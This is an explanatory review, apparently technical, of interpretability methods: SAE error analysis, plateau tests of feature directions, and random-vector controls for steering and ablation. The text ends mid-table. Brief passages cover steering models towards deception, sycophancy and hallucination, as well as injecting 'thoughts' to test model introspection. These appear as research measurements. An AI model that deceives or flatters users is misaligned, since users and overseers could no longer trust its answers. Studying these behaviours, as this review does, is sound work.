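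The first comparisons of directions tested the errors in SAE reconstructions. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's residual stream activations with their SAE reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. Measured by KL divergence, the reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. The ratio was still above two when he replaced the activation at only one token, so the cause wasn't a build-up of errors across the text. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

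This was worrying because SAE training penalizes all errors of the same length equally. If the errors that remain are unusually harmful, SAEs may be leaving out something the model needs, and a high explained variance would not reveal this.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey tested the latents of an SAE trained on a four-layer transformer. Setting the latents to zero or doubling them raised the model's loss more than random changes of the same length did. But Lindsey noted that isotropic random directions are arguably a weak baseline.

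An isotropic baseline makes SAE errors look unusually harmful and SAE latents look unusually influential. This is because SAE errors and the directions of SAE latents are both likely to lie where activations vary a lot, and GPT-2 is more sensitive to pushes there.

Lee and Heimersheim reran Gurnee's experiment on about two million tokens and several SAEs. As new baselines, they used their differences between unrelated activations, both real and covariance-matched. The isotropic baseline again had a much smaller effect than the reconstructions, but either new baseline closed most of the gap. At layer 6, SAEs with a wide range of L0 values had almost the same average KL divergence as the covariance-matched baseline. At other layers, the reconstructions were sometimes more harmful than that baseline and sometimes less.

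A random push into the right part of the space does about as much damage as an SAE error, at least on average, but SAE errors are still partly systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. A random direction drawn independently of the input can't be predicted this way.

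### SAE directions above and below the baseline

Lee and Heimersheim then tested individual latents that fired elsewhere in the data but not on the text in question. They pushed activations at layer 6 along each latent's decoder direction. The longest push was 101, compared with an average distance of about 82 between two real activations.

All the SAE directions had a greater effect than isotropic directions, as Lindsey had found. Compared with covariance-matched directions, some had a greater effect and some a smaller one. The result depended on two things:

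- **L0.** SAEs with fewer active latents had directions with larger effects.
- **Training objective.** *End-to-end* SAEs learn to preserve the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. At an L0 of about 30, the end-to-end directions had the smallest effect. Directions from a variant that also preserves activations in later layers fell in between for short pushes and came close to the ordinary SAE's for longer ones.

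The second result is surprising, because an SAE trained on the model's output should be better at finding directions that affect that output. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end directions are spread more evenly over the space, and so overlap less with the high-variance directions the model is sensitive to. In a forum write-up of the same experiments (2024), Lee explains the effect of L0 similarly, suggesting that the directions of sparser SAEs might simply be more aligned with the top principal components.

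If both explanations are right, this test mainly measures where a direction lies relative to the spread of activations, and gives much less evidence about whether the direction is one of the model's own units. Comparing each latent with random directions that have the same variance, instead of with the average covariance-matched draw, could show whether this is the case.

Lee and Heimersheim's results also weaken the earlier evidence for error correction. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that a push towards another real activation leaves the plateau sooner than a push towards a covariance-matched random point, but both pushes also remove part of the original activation. When Lee and Heimersheim used differences that did not include the original activation, the real and covariance-matched directions had nearly the same effect.

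That near-tie isn't strong evidence against error correction either, because the difference between two real activations is not a close substitute for a single feature. If that difference changes 200 features equally, each one changes by about 1/√200, or 0.07, of the length of the push. In the calculation above, a random push changes its most affected feature by 0.15. A difference of real activations would leave the plateau much earlier only if a few features accounted for most of it.

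### Building whole activations from latents

If an activation is just a sum of a few SAE directions, a new sum of other latents with similar strengths should behave like a real activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They pushed real activations towards four kinds of target in steps of length 0.5 and recorded the step at which the late-layer distance rose fastest.

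| Target of the push | Average step of the steepest rise | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 10.4 |
| Latents matched on relationships | 43.5 | 12.8 |
| Latents matched on frequency | 49.6 | 13.3 |
| Covariance-matched random point | 52.5 | 10.2 |

The frequency-matched targets, made by replacing each active latent with one that fires about as often, were only slightly better than random points. The relationship-matched targets also reproduced the angles between the strongest latent and the others, which closed most of the gap.

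The real and random targets were both about 40 away from the starting activation on average, so the steepest rise came about halfway to a real activation and about two thirds of the way to a random point. One would expect a change halfway between two real activations if each has its own stable region.

The relationship-matched targets succeeded partly because of how they were constructed. Giglemiani and colleagues chose each target's strongest latent so that its cosine with the original strongest latent was close to 0.42, the average cosine between two real activations. This brought the targets closer to the starting point, and closer targets tend to produce an earlier jump. When the researchers made the step size proportional to the distance, the lead over the frequency-matched targets shrank.

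They also used the artificial activations as starting points. Real activations had flatter plateaus than any of the artificial ones, including those matched on relationships. Tests showed that SAE reconstruction error contributed very little to this difference. The latents may therefore be useful building blocks, even though these methods of combining them leave out something that the model responds to.

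### Difference-of-means directions leave the plateau sooner

Both the SAE experiments and the real-activation experiments lacked directions that were good candidates for single features. In 2026, a forum study that Ferreira da Silva co-wrote tried *contrastive directions*, which are difference-of-means directions built from matched texts. For each of three concepts, the study used thirty pairs of prompts that differed only in that concept. The concepts were language (such as the same sentence in English and in Mandarin), programming language (Python or Haskell) and gender (male or female).

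The study then took ten new prompts from one side of each contrast and rotated their activations towards the other side. It compared three kinds of direction in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B:

- the contrastive direction for the concept;
- the directions of ten of the SAE latents that fired most strongly on the prompt;
- random directions, each the difference between the activations for two unrelated texts.

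The push took place at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen, the earliest layers with available SAEs. The response was measured as the distance between activations at the second-to-last layer.

In every combination the study reports, the contrastive direction left the plateau at a much smaller angle than the random directions. The SAE directions mostly behaved like the random ones. Adding the direction instead of rotating towards it gave the same pattern, as did measuring KL divergence or the angle between late-layer activations. The pattern also held for a push at layer 8 of Gemma, though with less pronounced plateaus. SAE latents chosen at random, or chosen because they fired strongly on the opposite side of the contrast, gave similar results.

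The larger response also came with a visible change in the text. In the comments on the study, Ferreira da Silva reported that steering Qwen from English towards Mandarin worked best at about 20°, where about 80% of the output tokens were in Mandarin. The response at the late layer peaked at about the same angle.

The random baseline in this study is much stronger than an isotropic one, but the comparison between contrastive and SAE directions is still uneven. A change from English to Mandarin affects almost every next-word prediction, whereas many SAE latents represent narrow features with little influence on the next word, so a latent might be a genuine unit of the model and still produce a small response. The contrastive direction also points from the prompt's own class towards real activations of the other class, while an SAE latent's direction usually has no such target. Using latents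 from the opposite class only partly addresses this, since the change from English to Mandarin may involve many latents at once.

### Comparing a direction with its mixtures

In a follow-up, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) avoid some of these problems by comparing directions with mixtures of those directions. They argue that a large response alone doesn't make a direction special. If the network corrects errors feature by feature, it should respond more to a push along one feature than to a push of the same size split between two features.

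They first find the angle at which a push along each direction breaks the plateau, meaning that the late-layer change passes a set threshold. The threshold is half the largest change that the less responsive of the two directions can produce. They then repeat the measurement for a series of mixtures, and fit an exponent *p* to the results:

( s cos φ / s₁ )ᵖ + ( s sin φ / s₂ )ᵖ = 1.

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the sines of the breaking angles for the two directions, and *s* is the sine of the breaking angle for the mixture. The angle φ sets the proportions of the mixture, and 45° gives an even mixture. Dividing by *s₁* and *s₂* removes any difference in how sensitive the model is to the two directions, so *p* depends only on how mixtures compare with pure directions.

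For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation gives

s = s₁ × 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

If *p* is 2, then *s* = *s₁*, and a push along the mixture breaks the plateau at the same size as a push along a pure direction. As *p* grows without limit, the mixture needs a push up to 41% larger, because the plateau then breaks only when one of the two components reaches its own threshold.

The main experiment pushed Gemma 2-9B at layer 2, starting from thirty short texts. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for each average exponent.

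| Kind of direction | Average p | 95% confidence interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Averaged random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | under 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | under 1% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | under 1% |

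MELBO searches for directions that have a large effect on later layers, without using labelled examples. Its interval barely excludes 2, but the intervals for contrastive directions and SAE latents are entirely above those for both kinds of random direction.

The effect is statistically significant but small. Even for contrastive directions, an equal mixture has to be pushed only about 6% further than a pure direction. By comparison, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the model's sensitivity to different directions, measured by KL divergence, could vary by a factor of about 70, so they abandoned a single threshold for all directions.

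The contrastive result replicated in five other models, including Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and with other layers, thresholds and sources of text. The average exponents in these tests were between 2.24 and 2.63. Gradually rotating 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones steadily lowered the typical exponent from about 2.4 to 2.0.

### Why an exponent of 2 can't single out features

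When *p* = 2 and two perpendicular directions are equally sensitive, every mixture of them is equally sensitive too, because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1. More generally, when *p* = 2, the response to a push *v* depends on vᵀAv, where *A* is a matrix of sensitivities. In *d* dimensions, *A* has at most *d* separate sensitivities, along perpendicular axes, so it can't make each of many thousands of overlapping features more sensitive than its neighbours.

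For a very small push, the KL divergence always has approximately this form, with the matrix *F* from the section on matching random directions in place of *A*. Tiny pushes therefore can't show an exponent above 2, however the model represents its features, so the test has to use pushes large enough to leave the plateau.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked the method on a small artificial network where they knew the true features. The network had two layers and 1,024 neurons, and it removed noise from 4 to 16 times as many features as it had neurons. Pairs of true feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, and random directions gave 2. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values for contrastive directions in language models.

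They infer that contrastive directions may be imperfect copies of true features, and that the exponents for the true features would be higher. The artificial network shows that this is possible, but they don't rely much on its exact values because it differs from a language model in its depth, its on-off features and its unusual activation function.

### What follows for SAE directions

The forum study treated its SAE result as evidence that SAEs do not find the features that models compute with. The follow-up makes this conclusion hard to maintain, because SAE latents had a higher exponent than the random baselines, and their exponent was not clearly different from that of contrastive directions. The two results can both be true, because the forum study measured how soon a push along a direction breaks the plateau, which the exponent does not capture. A model may be about as sensitive to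 SAE latents as to random directions, but still more sensitive to individual latents than to mixtures of them.

The forum study used latents that fired on each prompt, while the follow-up used the 33 most active latents from one SAE with about 16,000. Those 33 may be unusually good or unusually broad, so their exponent may not be typical of the rest. The follow-up tested SAE latents in only one of its six models. Both studies mainly pushed activations at early layers, where features may be simpler than the ones researchers usually want SAEs to find. In Lee and Heimersheim's tests at layer 6 of GPT-2, the result also depended on the type and sparsity of the SAE.

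The random-difference baseline in the follow-up may be easier to beat than it seems. Each direction is the average of 30 differences between unrelated activations. Averaging removes much of the clustering found in a single difference, so the result is close to a covariance-matched draw. Testing single differences would show whether the exponent rises only for features or also for directions between clusters of real activations.

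The plateaus have other possible explanations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention that real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that later layers may move a disturbed activation back to it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports that, in five of seven major open model families, layers correct the output of the layer before them. If this correction also counteracts part of an artificial push, it could make a model robust without a separate threshold for each feature. Neither explanation alone shows why mixtures of contrastive directions need a longer push, but the curved surface might if mixtures lead away from it more often than single concepts do.

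An exponent above 2 also isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest possible exponent and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later applied the method to the J-lens, a technique from Anthropic that assigns a direction to each token. They used 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words at layer 36 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. Contrastive directions in the same model passed the test, but the J-lens directions did not. English words were harder to test because only one pair was close enough to perpendicular to meet the usual limit. Since the J-lens had performed well on other tests, Ferreira da Silva wrote that the result lowered their trust in both the J-lens and their own method. Deciding which to trust would require a language model in which some of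 the true features are already known.

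## Random vectors as controls for steering

A sensitivity test perturbs a model's activations and measures how much the output changes in any way. In *steering*, researchers add a vector to the activations to produce a particular change, such as making the model flatter users less or making it more likely to talk about weddings. To claim that the vector's meaning caused the change, they have to show that other vectors of the same magnitude would not have caused it too.

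### The steering equation and the random arm

At each steered token position *t*, the activation vector *hₜ* in the chosen layer becomes

h′ₜ = hₜ + c v.

Here *v* is a direction and *c* is the steering strength. If a positive *c* strengthens a behaviour, a negative *c* should weaken it. The direction is often a difference of means, but it can also come from an SAE's decoder or a classifier trained on activations.

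The *random arm* of a steering study repeats the experiment with random directions in place of *v*. In an invented example, a model disagrees with users' false claims in 10% of its answers, and a vector meant to represent disagreement raises this to 60%. Random vectors of the same length raise it to 25% on average, perhaps because a disturbed model loses track of what the user said. Of the 50-point increase, 60 − 25 = 35 points are then due to the vector's direction, and a typical random vector of that length would have produced the other 15.

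The result can look very different at other strengths. This table extends the invented example.

| Strength | Disagrees, concept vector | Disagrees, random vectors | Difference | Fluent answers, concept vector | Fluent answers, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 4 | 30% | 12% | 18 | 96% | 97% |
| 8 | 60% | 25% | 35 | 90% | 91% |
| 16 | 55% | 48% | 7 | 40% | 45% |

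At strength 16, the concept vector still raises disagreement by 45 points, but random vectors raise it almost as much, and most answers are no longer fluent. Without the comparison to random vectors, this would look like a strong steering effect with some side effects.

Subtracting the effect of random vectors assumes that the general effect of perturbing the model and the specific effect of the steering direction add up. Results from Luo and colleagues suggest this is only roughly true. They steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy and measured how far its preference moved towards the truthful answer. Their difference-of-means vector moved it by 4.23, while isotropic random vectors that disturbed unrelated prompts equally moved it by 1.12 on average, which leaves a difference of 3.11 to attribute to the direction.

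Reversing the vector gives another estimate of the general effect. The reversed vector moved the preference by −3.90. If *g* is the general effect and *d* the effect of the direction, then g + d = 4.23 and g − d = −3.90, so *g* is about 0.17 and *d* about 4.07. The estimate of the general effect is therefore 1.12 or 0.17, depending on the method, so it makes sense to report the results for the concept vector, its reverse and the random vectors separately, and not just one difference.

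### What to hold fixed and what to measure

The random vectors should have the same length as the concept vector or, more strictly, cause the same disturbance on unrelated text. They should also be added to the same layer at the same tokens. Length means little by itself, since a vector of length 10 is a large change where activations have length 20 and a tiny one where they have length 1,000. Raj therefore also reports the length of each added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length in that layer.

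The choice of random vector can affect the result, but in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* it made very little difference. The steering effect, measured relative to each of five random vectors, averaged 4.94 in standardised units, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across the five.

An evaluation that scores only the target behaviour can favour steering that makes the model incoherent. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of public figures. As they increased the steering strength, the target behaviour typically became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. Across their trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for answers to a prompt that described the persona.

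One solution is to compare vectors at strengths that damage the model equally. Conmy and Nanda steered GPT-2 XL at a range of strengths and plotted the share of outputs containing target words against the model's loss on ordinary text. One vector is better than another if it gives a higher share at the same loss. Random vectors could be added to the same plot.

Measuring fluency doesn't detect every kind of damage. Raj chose settings that kept the estimated loss of accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks within three percentage points. The same settings lowered accuracy by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Raj didn't use to choose them. The GSM8K test used only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

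### Studies in which random vectors did little

Raj ran one of the largest controls with random vectors, covering four chat models, 109 combinations of layer and strength, and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Each test question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. Difference-of-means vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length moved it by about 0.1 points.

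Individual random vectors can have an effect even when their average effect is near zero, because increases and decreases cancel out. The next table therefore also shows how often the learned vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its 20 random vectors. The last column uses sign-flipped vectors, which come from the same example pairs with the labels scrambled.

| Model | Average gain, learned vector | Average gain, random vectors | Learned vector beats random | Learned vector beats sign-flipped |
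|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.8 points | 0.4 | 96% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | −0.1 | 91% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.3 | 0.2 | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.1 | 0.0 | 100% | 79% |

The sign-flipped vectors also had average gains close to zero, but they varied much more, since the learned vector often failed to beat the best of them. In Llama 3.1, it beat the best one in barely half of the settings. We would expect this if some sign-flipped vectors point nearly the same way as the learned one, as Luo and colleagues found.

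These comparisons cover only two-choice questions. Raj also tested open-ended answers, which a language model scored from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 1.86 → about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy moved in the intended direction both times. Hallucination rose by about 0.2 whether the models were steered towards it or away from it, which looks more like the effect of a general disturbance. Including random vectors in the free-writing test could have shown whether any steering of that strength makes these models hallucinate more.

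*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) steers models that take both images and text with emotion vectors, and measures the effect on the matching emotion and on competing ones. Random vectors of equal length, and vectors perpendicular to the emotion vectors, had average effects between −0.31 and 0.31. Unlike the emotion vectors, they did not separate the matching emotion from its competitors. Comparing emotions is a more demanding test than checking whether one score rises, because a general disturbance could raise all the emotion scores together.

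### Studies in which random vectors had a real effect

Random vectors are a stronger baseline when the goal is variety. In *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) present STARS, a method for making a model's answers to the same prompt differ more. STARS generates several answers in parallel. At every token, it calculates a separate vector for each answer, all perpendicular to one another, to spread the answers' activations apart.

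One of their experiments asked models to write 20 software tests for each of several programs. The score was the share of a program's lines that at least one test ran. These results are for a sampling temperature of 0.2, which is low enough that a model nearly always picks its most likely next token.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-1.1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Random vectors | 58.4% | 1.9% |
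| STARS | 91.4% | 39.0% |

Random vectors achieved 62% of the improvement that STARS did in Qwen, but almost none of it in Gemma. Their effect in one model is therefore a poor predictor of their effect in another.

The random vectors' success in Qwen may have little to do with variety among the tests. The share of Qwen's tests that ran without an error rose from 2.7% to 12.3%, so more programs had at least one working test. Zhu and colleagues also report that coverage from a single test was 57.3% with random vectors, and using all the tests added only about one point. With STARS, using all the tests raised coverage from 83.0% to 91.4%, which is better evidence that the tests differed from one another.

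On another benchmark, which asks for scientific ideas, random vectors once did better than STARS at the same strength. The score for producing many different ideas was 4.19 out of 10 without steering, 4.83 with random vectors and 4.57 with STARS, although a stronger setting of STARS reached 5.01. These results all come from a single random seed, so small differences may be noise. The software tests also used the layer where STARS worked best, which could put random vectors at a disadvantage.

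Steering along a random direction can also work against the intended effect. The single random direction in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* lowered the study's main outcome by 6.6 percentage points, which changes how large the steering effects appear.

| Steering at strength 16 | Compared with no steering | Compared with the random direction |
|---|---|---|
| To raise the outcome | +17.1 points | +23.7 points |
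| To lower the outcome | −24.4 points | −17.8 points |

Steering seems to work better downwards than upwards, but comparing it with a random direction reverses the order. A random control therefore doesn't always make a steering effect look smaller.

### Concept injection and reports of "thoughts"

Some researchers steer a model and then test whether it noticed. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In the prompt, Lindsey explained that researchers might inject a "thought" into the model's activations and asked whether it detected one. To make a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey took the activations for a request to talk about dust and subtracted the average activations for requests about other words.

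A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, identified the concept correctly and stayed coherent. At the best layer and strength 2, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

The trials without an injection show that the model doesn't say yes by default, but any large disturbance might still make it say yes. Lindsey therefore also injected random vectors. The model detected none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength that worked for concepts, and even then it detected only 9 out of 100. The test was also easier for random vectors, because they have no correct name for the model to give.

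But a vector doesn't seem to need a recognisable meaning for the model to detect it. Concept vectors with their signs reversed worked about as well as the originals at strength 4, though the words the model then gave ("mirror", "Pennsylvania") followed no obvious pattern. A reversed concept vector lies along the same line as the original, so the model may be responding to disturbances in the part of activation space that words normally occupy. Comparing isotropic and covariance-matched random vectors would help test this.

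Concept vectors might also make a model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting them during unrelated questions to which the answer was normally no, and found no increase in "Yes" answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) ran the same check on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, at eight layers and five strengths, and found that a general shift towards "Yes" explained the whole effect. Injection made the model more likely to say that it detected a thought, but also that humans can breathe underwater. A control using random vectors might have missed this problem, since a bias towards "Yes" could be specific to concept vectors.

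Researchers also have to decide which answer is correct when the injected vector is random. *Steering Awareness* (2025) injects 50 random vectors per model, scaled to the length of its concept vectors, and counts "no injection detected" as correct because the vectors have no meaning. Lindsey allows that a model may detect a disturbance even if it misidentifies the content. By that standard, reporting an injection for 9 of 100 random vectors is a partial success, while in *Steering Awareness* it would be a 9% false alarm rate.

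In another experiment, Lindsey used a control that tests more directly whether a vector's meaning matters. He inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer to a question and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude usually apologised and called it an accident, but it did this less often when the "bread" vector had been injected into its activations before the answer. The control was the vector for a different word, made the same way and differing only in meaning. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 apologised less often with the matching word's vector than with the other word's, so the presence of a word vector alone can't explain the effect.

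### Why beating random vectors isn't enough

Comparisons with vectors for other concepts can also show that a steering effect is less specific than a random control suggests. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steers models with vectors that represent tasks. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, while four comparison vectors of the same length ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.544 and a random one 0.175, but three other structured vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665. If the random vector had been the only comparison, the steering in Qwen would have looked specific to the task.

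Comparison with random vectors is also a weak test of whether the learned direction is exactly right. Luo and colleagues pooled their learned vector with 960 control vectors from their three methods and compared each vector's effect with its cosine similarity to the learned vector.

| Cosine with the learned vector | Average effect, as a share of the learned vector's |
|---|---|
| About 0 | 29% |
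| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Beating isotropic vectors, nearly all of which have cosines close to 0, shows only that the learned vector is better than directions almost perpendicular to it. A vector with a cosine of only 0.30 would usually beat them too. (The pooled vectors differ in more than their cosines, so the table describes a pattern and doesn't establish its cause.)

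Even a vector with a large and specific effect may not represent what its name suggests. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy vectors on pairs of prompts in which the user was either right or wrong about the same fact. With two models and two scoring methods, the vectors always made the correct answer more likely when the user was wrong. In three of the four combinations, they also made the correct answer less likely when the user was right. The vectors seem to have made the models more likely to contradict the user, whether or not the user was mistaken.

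Answer labels can cause a similar confusion. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, the average effect relative to random vectors was 4.94 with the original answer labels, 0.00 with the labels reversed, and 5.49 when answers were given directly, without labels. One explanation is that the steering vectors favour both a meaning and a label, and that these two effects cancel when the labels are reversed. Subtracting the effect of random vectors can't separate the two, because a random vector is unlikely to favour either.

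### AxBench and the comparison with simple methods

Random vectors are also a weak baseline for a steering method, since anyone can change a model's behaviour by writing a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) uses stronger baselines, comparing SAE features with simpler ways of making a model's answers include a given concept. One is to learn a direction from labelled examples, which a language model produces by answering instructions with and without the concept. The benchmark has 500 steering targets and also covers prompting and fine-tuning, in which further training changes the model's weights.

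SAE features did worse at steering than simple baselines, including prompting and directions learned from labelled examples. These baselines are practical methods rather than random vectors, so the ranking alone doesn't show how much of an SAE feature's score you could get by adding a random vector of the same size. A feature could easily beat random vectors and still be a poor choice for steering.

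*AxBench* scores more than the target concept, but it checks for side effects only in fluency and instruction following, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes. A loss like the one Raj found in mathematics could go unnoticed.

The SAEs' poor results may partly reflect how the features were chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled SAE features with a supervised procedure. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, on the same benchmark. The SAE's directions were evidently more useful for steering than the original scores suggested, at least when labelled data is used to choose them. A fair random control would apply the same selection procedure to random directions.

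Earlier results for steering with SAE latents were mixed, even against simple baselines. Conmy and Nanda found a latent for anger that steered better than the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm", producing more angry words at the same loss. For weddings, a combination of hand-picked interpretable latents did worse than the original steering vector, which came from a single pair of sentences.

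Whether steering can compete with prompting also depends on the behaviour. These are average scores out of 100 from Bas and Novak, who used difference-of-means vectors.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

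Steering had its largest advantage over prompting on hallucination, where it scored over 60 points higher. A random-vector control matters more for this result than for most, because a model may also start making things up if adding a vector, even a random one, makes it incoherent.

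## Random directions as controls for ablation and concept tests

Steering can show that a direction changes the output, but not that the model relies on it in normal use. *Ablation* tests this by removing the direction and measuring what the model loses. Researchers can also calculate, without changing the activations, how the output would respond to a small change along a concept's direction. Random directions serve as controls for both methods.

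### Removing a direction

To ablate a direction *v*, researchers replace each activation vector *x* with

x′ = x − (x · v) v.

The new vector has a value of 0 on *v* and the same values as the original vector on all directions perpendicular to *v*. In the three-neuron layer from the first section, image A has the activation vector (2, 0, 1), which has a value of 2.0 on the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Ablating that direction subtracts (1.2, 0, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, 0, −0.6).

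Ablating an SAE latent subtracts only what the latent adds, which is its activation times its decoder direction, so nothing changes where the latent is inactive.

Removing any direction does some damage because, under superposition, features outnumber dimensions and every direction overlaps with many features. Ablating a unit vector *v* from an activation *x* changes the value on a feature direction *u* by −(x · v)(v · u), which is rarely exactly zero. A random-direction control therefore tests whether ablating the chosen direction does more damage than ablating a comparable random one, or damage of a different kind.

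In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), ablating a random direction at all 80 layers of a language model changed the text of 42 of 50 completions in one run and 44 of 50 in a second. The frequency of the behaviour under study hardly changed. With ablation, it fell from 21 completions to 19 in the first run and stayed at 23 in the second.

### Why a random direction is often too easy to beat

Suppose a researcher ablates 20 learned directions in a layer of 768 dimensions, and 20 isotropic random directions as a control. On average, ablating the random directions removes 20/768, or 2.6%, of the variance. This holds however unevenly the variance is spread across directions, because the variances along 768 perpendicular directions add up to the total, and a random direction captures 1/768 of that total on average.

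Learned directions can hold much more of the variance than random ones. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) measured one learned direction in each of five representations. These directions held between 1.6% and 4.8% of the variance, while random directions averaged between 0.05% and 0.26%. Ablating twenty perpendicular directions that each hold 2% would remove 40% of the variance, about 15 times as much as the random control.

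Ablations that remove more tend to do more damage. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports 303 ablations of SAE latents in Pythia-410M, in which the latent's activation had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the resulting KL divergence. A prediction that also accounted for the output's sensitivity to the removed vector reached 0.997. This prediction is similar to the formula Luo and colleagues use for steering.

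A few high-variance directions can dominate a ranking of latents by ablation effect. Delisle and Tan excluded latents whose directions overlapped noticeably with the first principal component. In GPT-2, this removed 2.3% of the active latents, but the average effect of the top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats (units of natural logarithm) per prediction. In Gemma-2-9B, the average effect fell only from 0.018 to 0.015.

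Variance matching also works for sets of directions. The researcher draws 20 covariance-matched directions, makes them perpendicular to one another, and keeps the set only if it removes about as much variance as the learned directions. The share of variance a set removes is (v₁ᵀΣv₁ + … + v₂₀ᵀΣv₂₀) / tr(Σ), where Σ is the covariance matrix and tr(Σ), the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total variance.

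Adding more isotropic directions would be a poor substitute, because the control would have to remove about 307 dimensions instead of 20 to remove 40% of the variance. Variance matching also doesn't account for the average activation, which the ablation formula also removes. If the average is large along the learned directions, the control should match the squared length removed rather than the variance.

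Another option is to match the amount removed at every token. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) did this for an axis related to vision and language in the model Chameleon-7B. Removing the axis had an effect of 15.2 percentage points on the study's main measure. Twenty random directions, rescaled to remove a vector of the same length at each token, had an average effect of −1.9 points with a standard deviation of 3.6, and none had as large an effect as the axis. Strictly speaking, this control shifts activations along the random direction rather than removing it. If an activation has only a small component along that direction, subtracting a longer vector reverses the component's sign.

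Some researchers acknowledge that their random control is not well matched to the directions they test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared its chosen subspace with a random one that had the same number of dimensions, but the chosen subspace held a much larger share of the activations. By the paper's own account, the comparison therefore confounds "this direction in particular" with "a direction the model measurably uses".

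An unmatched control also makes the ratio between the two effects hard to interpret. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) ablated difference-of-means directions for 17 concepts in 29 language models, then measured the remaining separation between activations for texts with and without each concept. Ablating the concept directions reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Henry declines to treat the ratio of more than 900 as an effect size. The random figure is close to 1/*d*, the level expected by chance in *d* dimensions, so the ratio would double in a model twice as wide even if the concept direction had the same effect.

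### Amnesic probing

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses such information by removing it from the final layer and measuring how well BERT could still predict words.

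They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for two properties when the word to predict was visible in the input.

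| | Part of speech (12 classes) | Start of a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy before removal | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy of guessing the most common label | 31.8% | 59.3% |
| Directions removed, out of 768 | 264 | 36 |
| Word prediction, original | 94.1% | 94.0% |
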